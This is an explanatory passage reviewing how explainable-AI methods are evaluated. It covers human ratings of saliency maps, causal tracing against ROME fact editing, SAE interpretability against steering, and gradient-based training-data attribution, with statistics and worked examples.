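*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PASTA, a collection of 633,000 ratings, enough to train a network to predict such ratings. The ratings came from 24 trained annotators in India and cover 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images. Annotators rated, for example, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. They didn't have to use the explanations to do a task, so the ratings measure plausibility and clarity, not usefulness.

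The longer 2024 version of *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* compares annotators' ratings of the saliency maps with a faithfulness score that combines the effects of altering important and unimportant pixels. Ratings on the question about how annotators would explain the label themselves had correlations with this score of 0.03 to 0.04 for three ways of altering pixels and 0.11 for black patches. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 17,000 maps, so even correlations of 0.03 differ significantly from zero.

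This is much better evidence of a negligible relation than the trials with six methods. The maps aren't independent, because many explain the same photograph. But even if the sample were equivalent to only 1,000 independent maps, the 90% interval around 0.03 would run from about −0.02 to 0.08.

That interval applies only to the relation between ratings and this particular score. Noise in the ratings is unlikely to hide much of that relation, since five people rated each map and mostly agreed. The score may be a poor measure of faithfulness, as the higher correlation with black patches suggests. The calculation also pools several networks and datasets, so positive and negative relations could have cancelled out.

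Automatic scores are also poor at predicting how people rate counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that correlations between the scores and people's ratings were generally small and varied greatly between datasets. Combining several scores did not reliably improve the predictions.

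A network trained on the ratings predicts them better. For new images and new explanation methods, the best version of the PASTA score had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the majority rating of whether an explanation matched the annotator's own explanation, but only about 0.25 with the majority rating of ease of understanding. Kazmierczak and colleagues used the score to pick the highest-scoring map for each image from those produced by 13 methods. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all maps. The researchers conclude that developers can make explanations more appealing without making them less faithful, but the result also means that choosing appealing maps barely increased faithfulness.

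Changing a map to raise its predicted human rating is riskier than choosing among existing maps. Kazmierczak and colleagues also altered RISE, a method that builds maps by hiding random parts of an image, so that it favoured maps with high predicted ratings. In one example, optimising only for the rating raised it from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033, and the map highlighted some new areas and left out others. In a second example, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed. Two examples can't show how common such losses are, but a near-zero correlation between ratings and faithfulness among ordinary maps doesn't guarantee that a developer can optimise for ratings without losing faithfulness.

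## Interventions on the parts an explanation singles out

Some explanations identify a part of the model, such as the layer that stores a fact or the feature that represents a concept, rather than words or pixels in the input. An evaluator can test such an explanation by changing that part and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If the explanation gives each part a score, a stricter test is to check whether interventions work better on parts with higher scores.

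### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran the stricter test on causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores a fact. Causal tracing damages the model's input and then repairs one part of the computation at a time:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
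2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher runs the noisy input again, but copies the original activations back in at a few adjacent layers.
4. If the probability recovers, those layers carried information about the fact.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

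If copying back the activations at layers 4 to 8 raised the probability to 0.37, the tracing effect there would be 0.40.

ROME, an editing method by the same researchers who developed causal tracing, replaces one fact with another. It treats the last matrix $W$ in a layer's MLP (the part of the layer that processes each word separately) as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the last word of the subject, here "Needle". ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix to

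$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes the keys that commonly occur in ordinary text. If we multiply $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$, the fraction becomes 1 and the result is $v_*$, as intended. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the change small for common keys, which protects other facts.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, could complete correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers, and calculated a rewrite score:

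$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

The correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was near zero at most layers and −0.13 (95% interval −0.20 to −0.05) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing gives no insight into which layer to edit, although ROME's designers had used average tracing effects to choose the default.

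### Edits that almost always work

The success of these edits may have varied too little to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Hase and colleagues had tuned the editing methods to score no higher than 99%, but that limit still allowed nearly perfect scores.

The ceiling also makes the 94.7% less impressive. The regression errors in the paper imply that rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which we would expect if edits almost always worked at eight of the nine layers and almost always failed at the last one. The choice of layer therefore predicts success mainly because the last layer is a bad choice. Layer choice leaves only 5.3% of the variance unexplained, and the tracing effect explains about a fiftieth of that.

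Other measures of success had more room to vary, such as whether the model also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded. For that measure, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so it explained 3% of the remaining variance. This corresponds to a typical correlation within a layer of about 0.18 in size. The correlation is probably negative, because when Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for rewriting, rewording and leaving similar facts alone, the average tended to be slightly lower where the tracing effect was higher. The ceiling therefore doesn't seem to explain the lack of a useful positive relation.

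They also tried four other editing tasks. Tracing was most useful in Fact Forcing, which aims to make the model give the true answer even when noise is added to the subject, as in causal tracing. When they fine-tuned five adjacent layers, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance and tracing added 3.2 percentage points. That is 9% of the remaining variance, or a typical correlation of about 0.3 within a layer, so tracing effects are not pure noise. But Fact Forcing has little practical use, and some of the correlation may arise because the task and tracing use the same noisy inputs.

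Tracing effects for single facts seem noisy. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) ran tracing on GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, with three differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location. The effect peaked at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. They give only a few examples, so we can't estimate the reliability. If both the tracing effect and the rewrite score had a reliability of 0.3, an observed correlation of zero across 652 facts would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.26. But random error would not turn a positive correlation at layer 6 into one of −0.13.

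### Why editing can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model could store a fact in many layers but use only some of them. An edit elsewhere could then override the stored fact without replacing it. An example from Benz and colleagues fits this account. When GPT2-XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", words related to South Africa first appeared among its top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one.

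Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They started from an existing method for making a language model more truthful. The method selects the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between words) whose outputs best allow a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. It then adds a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs.

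With this kind of edit, the selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the edit and the selection both relied on the same activation statistics, so the edit may have worked poorly at heads where those statistics were noisy. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as training without any restriction on heads.

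A single head could also be enough. Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random, and five worked as well as training the whole model, though none of the five had scored highly with the classifier. If those 24 are representative, between 95 and 415 of the model's heads would work as well. The study covers one behaviour in one model, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. It still shows that a successful edit at a chosen location is weak evidence unless equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere.

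An intervention can work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose we replace the part of these hidden values along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part for an input of 5. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5.

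The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in normal use. Intervening on the direction (1, 1, 0) still worked perfectly, as if that direction carried the input to the output. Something similar happened when GPT-2 Small had to choose between two names. Changing one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, while replacing the whole layer's activations slightly increased that preference.

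Editing success is therefore a questionable target for anyone who wants to know where a model normally stores a fact. Hase and colleagues similarly say that tracing and editing answer different questions. Their correlations are good evidence that tracing poorly predicts where ROME works best, but they don't show that tracing fails to find where the model carries the information.

### Averages across layers

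Someone editing a model may want to choose one layer for all facts instead of one for each. The relevant correlation is then across layers, after averaging over facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured this correlation in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They edited four adjacent layers at a time, moving this window through the model.

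The rank correlation between average tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 for the LLaDA model and 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early and middle layers, but editing remained effective in later layers. Each correlation comes from fewer than 30 overlapping windows, so the 0.33 estimate is very imprecise.

Unreliable tracing probably doesn't explain Dream's lower correlation. Park and Jo also located facts by switching off MLP layers and by using gradients, and the results of each method had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those from tracing. All three methods pointed to nearly the same places for Dream's fact recall, but editing also worked elsewhere. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying edits at each position, which is more direct when a developer can run that many edits.

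Many researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026), for instance, selects the block of adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect in each of six models. A comparison in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives tracing some support. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at the traced layers and 94.8% at the last three layers, so both scores were again near the ceiling. The traced layers did better on a finer-grained test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9) but worse on a similar test of whether unrelated knowledge survived (17.4 against 19.8). Tracing failed more clearly in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026). In two Llama models, the tracing effect for the last word of the subject peaked in the lowest layers, but editing those layers damaged the models' general abilities, so the researchers edited middle layers instead.

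### Editing the layers that look up a fact

Knowing how a model recalls facts may be more useful when the goal is to remove a fact thoroughly. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes layers that look up a fact from later components that turn it into an answer. Methods like causal tracing measure effects on the answer, so they may favour the later components. An edit there could change the answer but leave the fact in the model's activations, so the model might still reveal it when asked a different question.

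To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at every layer, then selected the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. They fine-tuned only those layers to give a new answer and compared the results with those from fine-tuning components found by tracing, random components or the whole model. The lookup, traced and random selections contained the same number of parameters.

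Edits to the lookup layers were more robust. The edited models were less likely to give the old answer when questions came in another format, such as multiple choice, and retraining them on half of the original facts was less likely to bring back the other half. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

These results are good evidence that localisation can help, because the tests left much more room for differences than Hase and colleagues' rewrite scores. But Guo and colleagues compared only a handful of ways to choose components, so we can't tell from their results whether success rises steadily with a localisation score. They also used classifiers on the activations to check whether the old facts remained. The multiple-choice and retraining tests are more convincing, because the classifier check resembles the method used to choose the lookup layers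 for athletes.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) similarly distinguishes the layers involved in recalling a fact from the layers where an edit can change it. It combines causal tracing with direct tests of the weights, including transplanting them, to choose which layers to edit in models that process images and text.

### Interpretable features and steering

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give developers smaller parts to act on. A developer can steer a model by adding a feature's direction $v_f$ to the activation $x$ while the model writes:

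$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $m_f$ is a scale, such as the feature's maximum strength, and $\alpha$ is a factor the developer chooses. If a feature is described as representing cake, steering with it should make the model write about cake.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the automated score that tests descriptions of features. To measure steering, they had another language model rate the generated text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the topic of the instruction and was fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if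 any of them was zero. They averaged both scores over 100 features from each SAE.

Kendall's τ between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). This statistic is the share of SAE pairs with the same order on both scores minus the share with opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

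Wang and colleagues call this association relatively weak, but τ is usually closer to zero than an ordinary correlation. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.298 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Within a single language model, τ averaged 0.33. At that value, choosing the most interpretable of 30 SAEs would give a worthwhile expected gain in steering of about one standard deviation.

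The relation varied with sparsity:

| Active features per token | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and unrelated scores would often give values between −0.37 and 0.37, so the −0.22 is not good evidence that interpretability hurts steering in dense SAEs. The downward trend is more convincing, since a trend this steep would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the SAEs were independent. A developer could use interpretability as a guide to steering with sparse SAEs, but probably shouldn't with dense ones.

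Steering scores were also very low, averaging between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 for the three models. Many features must have scored zero, which leaves less variation for interpretability to predict.

### Did selecting features create the zero?

Wang and colleagues next looked for features that steer well. They amplified one feature at a time after the words "From my experience," and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next word changed. They ranked the features by this change, tried steering with various top groups, and kept the group that worked best for each SAE. Average steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40.

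After this selection, they report a τ of −0.069 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.07) and conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. But they had also changed what they were correlating. The new τ compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain in steering, not with its steering score after selection. These invented SAEs show why this matters:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
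|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 140% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 160% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 130% |
| D | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 150% |

Interpretability ranks these SAEs perfectly by steering score, both before and after selection, but τ between interpretability and the gain is exactly zero.

A zero correlation with the gain may even suggest that interpretability is still positively related to the final score. The gain is a ratio, so its logarithm is the log of the final score minus the log of the original score. If interpretability has zero covariance with that difference, it has the same covariance with both log scores, and its relation with the original score was positive. This is not a proof, because Kendall's τ is not a covariance, but the reported zero could come entirely from measuring the gain instead of the score.

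The selection causes further problems. Some of the groups contained only a few features, so their steering scores are noisier than averages over 100. Keeping the group that steered best also favours groups that scored well by chance. The interpretability score was still based on 100 random features from each SAE, not the selected ones, so the result doesn't show whether more interpretable features steer better among those that are effective. To test that, Wang and colleagues would need to correlate interpretability with steering score across the individual selected features.

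### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

An explanation can also single out part of the training data. For example, a developer may want to know which training passages led a model to output that Carleton College is in the USA. Passages that state this fact are an obvious guess, and a search engine can find them without using the model.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this guess on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 365 million passages from the web. They also developed TrackStar, a method that looks for influential passages using gradients. A passage's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. If the gradients for a passage and for a question with its answer point in similar directions, training on the passage should make the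 answer more likely. TrackStar scores each passage $z_m$ for a question $z_q$ by the cosine similarity of their gradients:

$$\text{score}(z_m, z_q) = \frac{G(z_m)\cdot G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_m)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}$$

Before this step, it scales down parameters whose gradients are usually large, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and reduces the weight of components that most questions share. Dividing by the lengths matters because long, irrelevant passages often have large gradients.

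Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts to compare TrackStar with BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which compares texts by meaning. They measured factual support by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top result always states the fact and 0.5 if the first passage that states it is always in second place. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten passages.

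| Method | Support, Wikipedia sentences | Influence, Wikipedia sentences | Support, training passages | Influence, training passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the answer. Even Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%.

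Across TrackStar and the six other gradient methods in the Wikipedia test, however, support and influence have a correlation of 0.96. Adding the text-search methods BM25 and Gecko lowers it to 0.22 (95% interval −0.52 to 0.77). Support would therefore have been a good guide for improving a gradient method, but a bad one for choosing between gradient methods and text search.

The influence measure also favours gradient methods. TrackStar uses gradients from the finished model, and the test takes one more gradient step from that same model. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training might have little effect at the end, because the model can already produce the fact. A better test would remove the passage and retrain the model, but this would take far too much compute at this scale.

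Many influential passages that don't state the fact still have an understandable connection to it. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the training data, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40% shared at least part of a name with it. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different person called Alemayehu, and the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the first name. TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact in larger models and later in training, so the difference between support and influence may be smaller in current models.

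Chang and colleagues also looked at 1,592 questions the model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". For the rest, none of the ten passages stated the model's answer, so a developer who searched the training data only for statements of the error would have missed those passages.
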